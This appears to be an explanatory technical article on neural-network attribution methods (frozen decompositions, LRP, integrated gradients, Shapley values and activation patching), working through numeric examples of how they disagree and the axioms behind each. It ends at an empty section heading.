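# When exact decompositions of a neural network's output disagree about its causes

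## What an exact decomposition is and what freezing a term means

An exact decomposition of a neural network's output is a set of numbers, one for each input or internal part of the network, that add up exactly to the output. Each number, called an attribution, is the share of the output that an analyst assigns to that input or part. Researchers use attributions to explain a language model's answer by identifying which words of the prompt mattered and which components turned them into the answer. But a single computation usually has many exact decompositions, and they can point to different causes.

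The simplest example is a product of two numbers. A network that scores film reviews takes a value of 5 from the word "good", multiplies it by 2, and outputs 10. The 2 comes from the word "very" and acts as a gate, which is a quantity that scales another one up or down. One way to divide the 10 treats the gate as a fixed setting, so "good" receives all 10 and "very" receives nothing. Another gives 5 to each word, which also adds up to 10. A reader who saw only one of these divisions would conclude either that "very" played no part in the score or that it mattered as much as "good", depending on which one they saw.

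Researchers met this problem in LSTMs, an older type of network for text in which gates control what enters and leaves a memory cell. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four rules for passing credit back through the product of a gate and a signal. One gives all the credit to the signal, one splits it in half, and two divide it in proportion to the inputs of the two units, one using signed values and the other absolute values. All four preserve the total. Arras and colleagues favored giving the gate no credit because designers put gates into the LSTM to control the flow of information, not to be information. They also gave a mathematical argument, which credits each factor with its change from the nearest point where the product is zero. An LSTM gate is always above zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is. The gate therefore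 has the same value at both points and gets no credit. They noted that other gate and signal functions would suggest another rule.

They then tested the rules on 1,849 sentences from film reviews, deleting up to five words from each in order of relevance. In sentences the model had classified correctly, deleting the words ranked highest by the signal-takes-all rule reduced accuracy about as much as deleting those ranked highest by the best methods tested. The other three rules did little better than deleting words at random. This is fairly strong evidence for the signal-takes-all rule in one kind of network, if the aim is to find words whose deletion matters.

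### One equation and many unknowns

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the standard formal definition. For a function F with inputs x₁ to xₙ, an attribution is a list of numbers a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a reference input that represents absence. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people who blame a cause are implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and a network needs some concrete input to play that part: a black image, say, or a vector of zeros in place of each word. Completeness, which other authors call conservation, is then the requirement that

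a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

With a baseline of zero for both gate and value, the attributions in the example must add up to 10. With a baseline of 1 for both, the product at the baseline is 1, so the attributions must add up to 9.

Completeness is one equation in n unknowns, so an analyst can choose n − 1 of the numbers freely and set the last one to make the sum correct. The gate and the value could get 0 and 10, 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or −90 and 100. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), 999 numbers are free. Researchers therefore add conditions, called axioms. One axiom in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) is that an input with no effect on the function gets zero. Enough axioms can leave only one method, but which one depends on the axioms chosen. Integrated gradients and the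 Shapley value, two widely used methods, are both complete but still disagree on simple functions.

In large networks, analysts usually choose a rule for each kind of operation rather than choosing each free number separately. The main decision is what to freeze. A frozen term is a quantity that the network computes from the input but that the analyst treats as a constant, so it receives no credit. A propagated term receives credit and passes it back to whatever produced it. In the example, freezing the gate assigns all 10 to the value, which passes it back to "good". Propagating through both the gate and the value also gives some credit to "very".

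### Where a transformer multiplies

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps a running sum of vectors at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Every layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), each of which takes the current sum as input and adds its output to the sum. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the sum into logits, one score for every possible next token.

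Addition poses no problem for attribution, because a sum is already a decomposition. Multiplying by a matrix of fixed weights poses no problem either, because applying the matrix to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Attribution becomes difficult when the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, or divides one by the other, as a transformer does in several places.

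- Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes three projections of the residual stream: queries, keys and values. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each available position to get a score. Both factors come from the input.
- A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, dividing each by a total that depends on all the scores. These weights are the attention pattern.
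- The head multiplies each position's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. Weights and values both depend on the input, so this is the gate-times-value problem again, once for every pair of positions.
- The MLP processes each position separately through a set of neurons, and each neuron applies a curved function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In many recent models the MLP contains a literal gate. Llama 3, for instance, computes two numbers from the same vector, passes one through a function called Swish, and multiplies them. Swish can equal zero, so the argument that Arras and colleagues made for LSTM gates does not carry over by itself.
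- Normalization layers rescale the residual stream before other components use it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5 and becomes (0.2, 1.4). Had the second entry been 1, the first would have stayed at 1. Whatever wrote the 7 therefore affected the first entry too.

### How freezing makes the sum exact

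Suppose an attention head gives weight 0.8 to token A and 0.2 to token B, and their values along the direction that matters for the output are 10 and 5. The head outputs 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If the analyst freezes the attention weights, treating them as constants, the output is a weighted sum of the values. A contributes 8 and B contributes 1, which add up to the full output of 9.

Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns. The second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, so the logits become a linear function of the tokens. They worked with small models that had no MLPs and set normalization aside, treating it as a variable rescaling. They split the computation this way to separate where a head attends, which the queries and keys determine, from what it moves once it attends there. Freezing the patterns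 lets them study what a head moves and leave where it attends for later.

In the same year Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, wrote the output of a whole attention block as an exact sum over its input tokens. The block in their models, BERT and RoBERTa, consists of the attention heads, the addition to the running sum and a normalization layer. In their formula the attention weights and the normalization divisor keep the values the model computed, so both are frozen terms, and the constant that the normalization layer adds stands as a separate item that belongs to no token. They used the sum to ask how much of a position's new vector comes from other tokens and how much from its own old vector. For BERT-base, attention weights alone put the share from other tokens at 97% on average. Measuring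 the vectors that attention moves gave 85%. When they counted the old vector that the block adds back in, the share dropped to 22%, and with normalization included it was 19%. The model was the same throughout, and most of the fall came from widening the part of the block that the count covered. (The shares compare lengths of vectors, which do not themselves add up, so they are a summary built on top of the exact sum.)

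MLPs need one more decision, because applying a nonlinear function to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each part and adding. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, ReLU of the total is 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution and adding gives 3. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) applied integrated gradients to the nonlinear function alone, which keeps the sum exact.

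Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, instead froze every nonlinear term at its computed value: the normalization divisor, the attention pattern, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP, such as Llama 3's Swish gate. This leaves a linear map from the input vectors to the model's final vector, with one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. Golden demonstrated this in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, among others, without changing their weights or outputs.

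The ordinary derivative of the network does not reproduce the output in this way. In the gate example, the output rises by 5 for each unit of gate and by 2 for each unit of value. Multiplying each factor by its own rate and adding the results gives 2 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 20, twice the true output, because the sum counts the product once for each factor. Freezing the gate removes one of the two counts.

As Golden points out, the map is exact only at the input that produced it. If "very" is replaced with a word that sets the gate to 0.5, the network outputs 2.5 but the frozen map still gives 10. Exactness at a single input is also easy to get. Any function f with f(0) = 0 equals x times the ratio f(x)/x, so freezing that ratio at an input always gives the right output there. For f(x) = x³ at x = 2, the frozen ratio is 4 and 4 × 2 = 8, although the function's slope at that point is 12. A near-zero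 error therefore confirms that the arithmetic is correct but doesn't show whether the frozen factors deserved credit for the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze attention patterns and normalization divisors to trace computations in Anthropic's models. They likewise warn that matching a model's outputs exactly does not guarantee matching its mechanisms.

### Measures that change something and rerun the network

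Other measures are based on interventions. The leave-one-out score of an input is the output on the full input minus the output with that input removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this score as its benchmark. Computing it requires a separate run of the network for each input, so long prompts take a lot of compute. In a purely linear network, the score agrees with the obvious decomposition, which credits each input with its weight times its value, because removing the input subtracts that amount from the output.

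This agreement fails under multiplication. In the film-review example, setting either the gate or the value to zero brings the output from 10 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 10, and the scores add up to 20. In the attention head, deleting token A raises B's weight from 0.2 to 1, because the weights must add up to 1. The output becomes 5, so A's score is 9 − 5 = 4, half of its frozen attribution of 8. Deleting B instead moves all the weight to A and raises the output to 10, so B's score is −1, whereas its contribution with the weights frozen was +1. B adds a little to the output through its value but takes away more by drawing attention from A, and freezing the weights leaves out this second effect. The scores also depend on how a token is removed, because a token with a vector of zeros, unlike a deleted one, would still take a share of the attention.

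An analyst can also intervene on internal components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow two terms from the study of causation. The total effect of a component is the change in the network's output when the analyst removes or replaces what the component computes and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its original output, so the difference reaches the logits only through the direct path. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components change their outputs and make up the other 0.3.

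Direct effects connect the two families. McGrath and colleagues fix the divisor of the last normalization layer at its value from the normal run, which makes each layer's contribution to the logits linear, and they show that each layer's share then equals its direct effect. A frozen decomposition thus predicts the result of an intervention that also holds the frozen parts fixed. In the attention example, setting A's value to zero while holding the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the output from 9 to 1, a drop of 8, which is the amount the decomposition assigned to A.

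The usual way to intervene inside a model is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's internal activations during a run with ones saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. It is also called causal tracing, resample ablation or interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the first two runs.

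Later components still respond to an ordinary patch, so it measures the total effect. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst also has to hold the later components at their original outputs. The choice of replacement matters for the same reason as the choice of baseline. Zeros and an activation from another prompt represent a component's absence differently, so they can give different results. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts because the effect varied considerably between replacements.

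## Three multiplied inputs and credit that depends on the order of multiplication

Leave-one-out needs one run of the network per input, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every input in a single backward pass. LRP starts with the output score and redistributes it backward one layer at a time, dividing each unit's credit among the units that fed into it, until all the credit is on the inputs. If every division preserves the total, the input scores add up to the output, which satisfies the conservation requirement. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues present LRP as a collection of these division rules, which differ by type of layer.

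For a layer that adds up weighted inputs, a common choice is the epsilon rule. An input with value xᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, and receives credit in proportion to that contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the credit that unit j holds, the sum over k covers all of the unit's inputs, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a unit that holds a credit of 10. The contributions add up to 1, so with ε = 0 the inputs get 30 and −20. With ε = 1 they get 15 and −10, and half of the credit disappears. The decomposition is therefore exact only as ε approaches zero. In that limit, the rule matches leave-one-out in a purely linear network.

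Products need their own rule for dividing credit. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for transformers, splits it equally between the two factors. In an attention head, half goes to the attention weights and half to the values. This favors neither factor, but a paper by You and colleagues shows that with three factors, the credit each one gets depends on which two the network multiplies first.

### Two ways to group the same product

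One example is the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which outputs 24. Credit for each product is split equally between its two factors. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₁x₂ and x₃ each get 12, and the 12 for x₁x₂ splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. The final credits are 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6 instead. Both sets add up to 24, but x₃ looks twice as important as x₁ in the first network and half as important in the second, even though the two networks have the same output and gradients for every input.

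An input's credit depends only on how many multiplications lie between it and the output, each of which halves the credit. Any three numbers with a product of 24 would therefore get the same credits. In a network that multiplies ten numbers one after another, the last number would get half of the credit and the first two would get 1/512 each.

Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input in both networks, since setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. Regrouping can't affect these scores, because they depend only on outputs, but they add up to 72, three times the output being explained. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 8 to each input under either grouping, and these scores add up to 24. A rule that divides the credit among all three factors at once gives the same scores.

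Freezing also assigns the same credit whichever pair the network multiplies first. If an analyst freezes x₁ and x₂ as gates, x₃ gets all 24 units of credit. But the analyst has to decide in advance which input is the signal, and the function x₁x₂x₃ provides no basis for choosing.

### Two networks with the same weights

To see whether this matters outside a toy product, You and colleagues built small networks that allow the same regrouping. A standard attention head applies softmax between its two multiplications, which fixes their order. Linear attention omits the softmax, leaving the product QKᵀV, where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of K so that the shapes fit. A program can compute this product as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV).

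They trained the networks on MNIST handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, so each image became a sequence of 196 positions. The two networks shared their initialization and weights and reached about 85% accuracy. For each image, You and colleagues computed integrated gradients, LRP scores with the equal split, and leave-one-out scores. For the leave-one-out scores, they set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted digit's logit. They then averaged the correlations between the three sets of scores over the images.

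| Method | Correlation between the two networks | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with equal split | 0.79 | 0.07 in one network, −0.07 in the other |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 in both |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The equal split explains why LRP's two maps are similar but not identical. When the program computes (QKᵀ)V, the values get half of the credit, and the queries and keys get a quarter each. When it computes Q(KᵀV), the queries get half, and the keys and values get a quarter each. Every pixel contributes to the queries, keys and values, so its two scores combine the same three parts in different proportions. In the example with 2, 3 and 4, each input contributes to only one factor, so no mixing reduces the difference between the two orders.

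Integrated gradients ignores the grouping completely, yet it agrees with removal even less than LRP does. Ignoring the grouping guarantees that a method gives both networks the same answer, but not that the answer measures the effect of removal. Leave-one-out compares the image with a copy that lacks one pixel, whereas integrated gradients adds up slopes along a line from a baseline to the image. Suppose the example has a fourth input, set to 10, so that the function is x₁x₂x₃ + x₄. Leave-one-out gives 24, 24, 24 and 10, because it assigns the whole product to each of its factors. Integrated gradients gives 8, 8, 8 and 10, because a complete method has to divide the product among them. The fourth input moves from last place to first, and the correlation between the two lists is exactly −1.

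Linear attention also multiplies three quantities that come from the image, so the same effect could account for part of the −0.37. The minus sign may also come partly from the processing, because You et al. divided each map by its total before comparing, which reverses every sign in a map whose total is negative.

This is solid evidence that LRP with the equal split depends on the grouping, but the network has one layer, no softmax and low accuracy for MNIST. You et al. say only that standard attention may have the same problem. Their separate experiments on BERT concern whether credit should pass through the attention weights at all. Triple products do occur in standard transformers, though. The vector a head reads has usually passed through a normalization layer, so the head multiplies an attention weight, the reciprocal of the normalization divisor, and a vector from the residual stream.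 An analyst could group the divisor with the vector or with the weight. Splitting credit equally at both products would give the vector a quarter of the credit in the first case and half in the second.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs. Implementation invariance is the requirement that an attribution method give such networks identical attributions. Their counterexample for LRP needs no multiplication of inputs, only a different placement of ReLU:

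f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. The last unit of f receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and a constant −1, which gets no credit under the formula above. The contributions of the inputs add up to 2, so the epsilon rule assigns them credits of 1.5 and −0.5. The network g subtracts the 1 from x₁ earlier, so its last unit receives 2 and −1, which are also the credits. Both pairs of credits add up to 1, but the rule spreads the effect of the constant over both inputs in f and assigns all of it to x₁ in g.

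Gradients avoid this because of the chain rule. Multiplying the rates of change through any intermediate quantity gives the same result as differentiating directly. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP replaces these rates with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

Later researchers found similar failures with batch normalization, a layer that, after training, multiplies each signal by one constant and adds another. An engineer can merge this layer into the preceding one without changing the function, but some LRP rules then assign credit differently. For example, a unit might add 3 and −5 to get −2, which batch normalization multiplies by −1 to get an output of 2. If the layers are separate, a rule that credits only positive contributions passes the credit of 2 back to the unit and then gives all of it to the input that contributed 3.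 If they are merged, the contributions become −3 and 5, and the rule gives all the credit to the other input. The merged version is better here, because the input credited in the separate version lowered the output.

The usual fix, which Samek and colleagues describe, is to merge batch normalization with its neighboring layer after training and before running LRP. You and colleagues suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units in the same way, but they did not test this. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the corresponding fix is the three-way split. However, merging removes only the differences that an analyst has noticed. Merging every layer would turn the network into a single block, and a layer-by-layer method could no longer be applied.

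### Whether the order is a mechanism or only notation

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the axiom by describing attribution as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a description that doesn't mention an implementation. They also think explanations should not vary just because training from different random starting points produced different weights for the same function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without the axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of how it separates one answer from another. An invariant method can still reveal a flaw in a network's construction if the flaw affects its outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule got identical integrated gradients despite having different neighbors, and traced this to an architecture that had not fully combined the features of atoms and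 pairs of atoms.

Samek and colleagues defend LRP on practical grounds. They accept its reliance on the model's structure in exchange for explanations that are fast and robust, and note that researchers have not agreed on which axioms an explanation must satisfy. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) argue on principle that understanding a network requires examining its internal steps as well as its inputs. Invariance can't hold in full once an analyst assigns credit to internal components. The network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃, for example, contains a unit with the value 6 that has no counterpart in the other network. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines attribution methods on functions, which makes invariance automatic, but accepts that a method could take the implementation into account.

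On the functional view, the difference between credits of 6 and 12 doesn't reflect any difference in the function. Swapping x₁ and x₃ leaves the function unchanged, and no experiment on the inputs could tell the two networks apart. On the mechanistic view, the order of multiplication is a real fact about the mechanism because an experiment inside the network can reveal it. In (x₁x₂)x₃, an experimenter can overwrite the intermediate value x₁x₂ = 6 with 3, and the output falls to 12. The other network never computes x₁x₂, so this experiment can't be run on it.

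The credits still don't measure the order of multiplication. Setting x₁x₂ to zero lowers the output by 24, and so does setting x₃ to zero, so these interventions give no reason to rate x₃ twice as high as x₁. The factor of two comes from the analyst's decision to halve the credit at every product. The mechanistic argument justifies giving the two networks different explanations, but not these credits. An explanation of the mechanism should state directly that the network combines x₁ and x₂, then scales the result by x₃.

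Linear attention can be computed as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) with the same weights, and a programmer might choose between the two orders purely for speed. The order is just notation if we want to know which pixels mattered, but it matters if we want to know how information moves between positions. With 196 positions, QKᵀ is a table of 38,416 numbers recording how strongly each position reads from each position. With 32-dimensional keys and values, KᵀV has 1,024 numbers and no entry for any pair of positions, so a program that uses the second order never computes an attention pattern.

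*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) usefully reads the axiom as a comparison of two models under the same explanation setup. In that paper, the setup includes an assumed graph of how the inputs cause one another, which stays fixed while the model varies. An analyst can likewise declare a grouping as part of the question. The 6, 6 and 12 split is a problem because it depends on a programmer's choice that nobody declared. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further and argues that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That view fits the three-way product fairly well, but it fits the batch-normalization example badly, because there anyone can remove the credited input and see the output rise.

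### LRP as message passing

Xiong and colleagues also give LRP a firmer mathematical basis. They define a walk as a path through the network that visits one unit in each layer. To find a walk's relevance, they start at the output and multiply the shares of credit that each unit passes back to the next. The product has the same form as the probability of a sequence of events in which each event depends only on the one before, except that relevance can be negative. An input's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all the walks that reach it. They prove that LRP's backward pass computes these sums by sum-product message passing, a standard algorithm for calculating probabilities.

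The result identifies the terms that add up to an LRP score, and it extends to any set of units in any layers. Xiong and colleagues also rescale the shares at each step to add up to 1, provided their sum is positive, so that the total credit neither shrinks nor grows. They tested the extension on an ordinary network for MNIST, where they removed pairs of hidden units in different layers, separately and together, to measure each pair's joint contribution. The relevance of the walks through each pair correlated at 0.95 with this measure, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the units' separate LRP scores. For triples that included an input pixel, the correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.01.

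None of this determines how to divide credit at a product. Xiong and colleagues leave the shares as adjustable coefficients and note that analysts typically set them to extremes, such as 0 for a gate and 1 for the signal. They also define relevance on a particular layered graph, so regrouping a product changes what they measure. With equal shares, the walks from 2, 3 and 4 have relevance 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the graph for (x₁x₂)x₃, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the graph for x₁(x₂x₃). Both sets add up to 1 and satisfy all the framework's laws.

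## Two sets of axioms that give different answers for the same function

Neither integrated gradients nor the Shapley value depends on how a network groups its multiplications, but the two can give different attributions when an input appears more than once in a product.

A simple case is f = a·b² with a = 3 and b = 2, so f = 12. A network could compute this as the volume of a box with height a and a square base with sides of length b. Squares like b² are common in transformers because the two numbers an MLP multiplies often come from the same vector. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients assigns 4 to a and 8 to b. The Shapley value assigns 6 to each, and freezing b² assigns all 12 to a.

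### Three ways to divide 12

Freezing b² at 4 turns the function into 4a, so a gets 4 × 3 = 12 and b gets 0.

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs from the baseline to their actual values together, along a straight line. It credits each input with the part of the change in output that its own movement causes:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only input i varies, and t runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The integral is the average of that rate along the line. In the example, the line is a = 3t and b = 2t.

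- The rate for a is b² = 4t², which averages 4/3. Since a moves by 3, it gets 3 × 4/3 = 4.
- The rate for b is 2ab = 12t², which averages 4. Since b moves by 2, it gets 2 × 4 = 8.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. Applied to a network, it switches the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value, credits each with the change in output at its turn, and averages over all possible orders:

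φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, there are only two orders. If a changes to its actual value first, the output stays at 0 because b is still 0, and changing b then raises it to 12. If b changes first, the output rises to 12 when a changes. Each input's average contribution over the two orders is 6.

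All three results come from routes between (0, 0) and (3, 2). Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, and the Shapley value averages the two routes along the edges of the rectangle. Freezing b² gives the same result as the route that moves b first and then a. Sundararajan and colleagues call any method that adds up gradients along one such route a path method. The shares add up to 12 on every route, but an analyst can give input a any share from 0 to 12 by choosing among routes that never move an input backward.

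### Moving the baseline to (1, 1)

Suppose the analyst compares the box with a cube with sides of length 1. The baseline output is then 1, so the attributions must add up to 11.

For integrated gradients, the line is now a = 1 + 2t and b = 1 + t. The rate for a is (1 + t)², which averages 7/3, and a moves by 2, so a gets 14/3, or about 4.67. The rate for b is 2(1 + 2t)(1 + t), which averages 19/3, and b moves by 1, so b gets 19/3, or about 6.33.

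Raising a alone takes the output from 1 to 3, raising b alone takes it from 1 to 4, and raising both takes it to 12. If a goes first, a gets 2 and b gets 9. If b goes first, a gets 8 and b gets 3. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 5 to a and 6 to b.

| Method | Credit for a and b, baseline (0, 0) | Credit for a and b, baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 and 8 | 4.67 and 6.33 |
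| Shapley value | 6 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| b first, then a | 12 and 0 | 8 and 3 |
| a first, then b | 0 and 12 | 2 and 9 |

Freezing b² at 4 accounts for only 8 of the 11, because 4a rises by 8 when a goes from 1 to 3. The other 3 come from raising b while a is still 1. A decomposition that freezes one factor can therefore be exact against a baseline of zero but leave a remainder against a different baseline.

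A baseline of (0, 2) removes the disagreement. Only a differs from its baseline value, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign all 12 to a, as the frozen split does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a similar example, the product x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both splits are valid, but they compare the input with different baselines. Freezing b² is likewise valid as a measure of how much the height adds once the base is given.

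### The axioms that both methods satisfy

Aᵢ(F) denotes the credit a method assigns to input i of the function F. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value share five properties.

- Completeness: the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′). Along the straight line, the chain rule makes the inputs' contributions add up to the change in output at every step. For the Shapley value, every order starts at F(x′) and ends at F(x).
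- Linearity: Aᵢ(αF + βG) = αAᵢ(F) + βAᵢ(G) for any numbers α and β. Rates of change and differences in output both combine in this way.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets 0. Its rate of change is always 0, and so is the effect of switching it.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes F, and the two have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal credit. The straight line keeps two such inputs equal all the way, so their rates match. For the Shapley value, each order has a partner in which the two trade places.
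- Sensitivity: if only one input differs from its baseline and the output differs too, that input gets some credit. Both methods give 0 to inputs that stay at their baseline, so completeness assigns the whole difference to the one that moved.

Shapley proved that exactly one method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. This doesn't rule out integrated gradients, because the theorem applies these conditions to the table of on/off outputs v, whereas the list above applies them to the function F. For a·b² at a = 3 and b = 2, with a zero baseline, the table contains 12 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The two inputs are interchangeable in this table, so symmetry requires 6 for each. Symmetry doesn't require this when applied to the function, because swapping the inputs' values changes the output to 2 × 3² = 18.

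*Local Additive Feature Attribution* outlines the proof, which breaks any such table into a sum of simple games, each with a nonzero value only when every member of some group is present. Symmetry and completeness split each game's value equally within its group, dummy assigns zero to every other input, and linearity adds up the results. With the baseline at (1, 1), the 11 units consist of 2 for a alone, 3 for b alone and 6 that need both. Splitting the 6 equally gives 2 + 3 = 5 for a and 3 + 3 = 6 for b.

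The table omits the function's values when inputs are between off and on. The functions a·b² and 2ab both equal 12 at (3, 2) and have the same table, so the Shapley value gives 6 and 6 for both. Integrated gradients gives 4 and 8 for a·b² but 6 and 6 for 2ab. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that infinitely many methods satisfy the four conditions once inputs can vary continuously. Choosing one of them requires a further condition.

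### Proportionality and demand monotonicity

Economists had already studied this choice as a problem of sharing costs. Customers demand different amounts of some goods, a function gives the total cost of serving them, and someone has to divide that cost among them. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the Shapley value to continuous quantities, and integrated gradients is their method with a baseline added. Billera and Heath's 1982 paper *Allocation of Shared Costs* drew on that work and showed that exactly one procedure for setting costs per unit has four desirable properties. Cornell University adopted the Aumann–Shapley rule for its internal telephone bills.

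Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, showed which conditions separate the main methods. They assumed additivity, which is a weaker form of linearity, and dummy. They then considered four more conditions, three of which matter here:

- Scale invariance: changing the unit in which a good is measured does not change anyone's share.
- Demand monotonicity: a customer who demands more does not pay less.
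- Average cost pricing: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, every customer pays the same price per unit.

Among methods with additivity and dummy, only the Aumann–Shapley method satisfies both scale invariance and average cost pricing. The methods that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity are those that average over orders, as the Shapley value does. Demand monotonicity and the fourth condition, an upper limit on shares, give a third method, serial cost sharing. No other combination of the four conditions is possible, so none of these methods can satisfy both demand monotonicity and average cost pricing.

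Sundararajan and Najmi carried these results over to machine learning. Their counterpart to average cost pricing is proportionality, which requires each input's credit to be proportional to its value when F depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. They characterize integrated gradients and the Shapley value using linearity, dummy, symmetry and a broader form of scale invariance that also covers shifts of the zero point, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. Adding proportionality to these axioms gives integrated gradients, and adding demand monotonicity instead gives the Shapley value.

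Proportionality leads to the 4 and 8 in a few lines. With a zero baseline, scale invariance and linearity require a method to give a the same fraction of a·b² whatever the values of a and b. The function

(a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³

depends only on the sum, so proportionality gives a the amount a(a + b)² = a³ + 2a²b + ab². By linearity the terms must match one by one, so a gets ab² out of 3ab², which is one third. One third of 12 is 4. At a = 5 and b = 1 the function equals 216, and integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley value gives 170 and 46, because it splits the two mixed terms equally.

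Demand monotonicity counts against integrated gradients instead. Suppose the network ignores any part of b above 2, so that f = a·min(b, 2)². At a = 3 and b = 2, integrated gradients still gives 4 to a and 8 to b. If b rises to 4, the output stays at 12, but the credits become 8 and 4. This is because the straight-line path now reaches the cap halfway, and all the credit after that point goes to a. The result violates demand monotonicity because raising b halves its credit, even though raising b can never lower the output. The Shapley value gives 6 to each input in both cases.

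Proportionality is easier to justify when the inputs are interchangeable. It suits investors who put dollars into one fund, because a dollar has the same effect whoever invests it. It is harder to justify for the height and side of a box, whose sum has no particular meaning. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* also concedes that the condition seems to fit cost sharing better than machine learning. Demand monotonicity doesn't require interchangeable inputs, but an analyst who cares how the output grows between the baseline and the input may find the equal split of a·b² too crude.

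The frozen split, which always moves b before a, satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, scale invariance and demand monotonicity. It fails symmetry because it treats b differently from a by design. An analyst who thinks one input is a gate and the other a signal is rejecting symmetry on purpose.

### The 2017 uniqueness claim and its corrections

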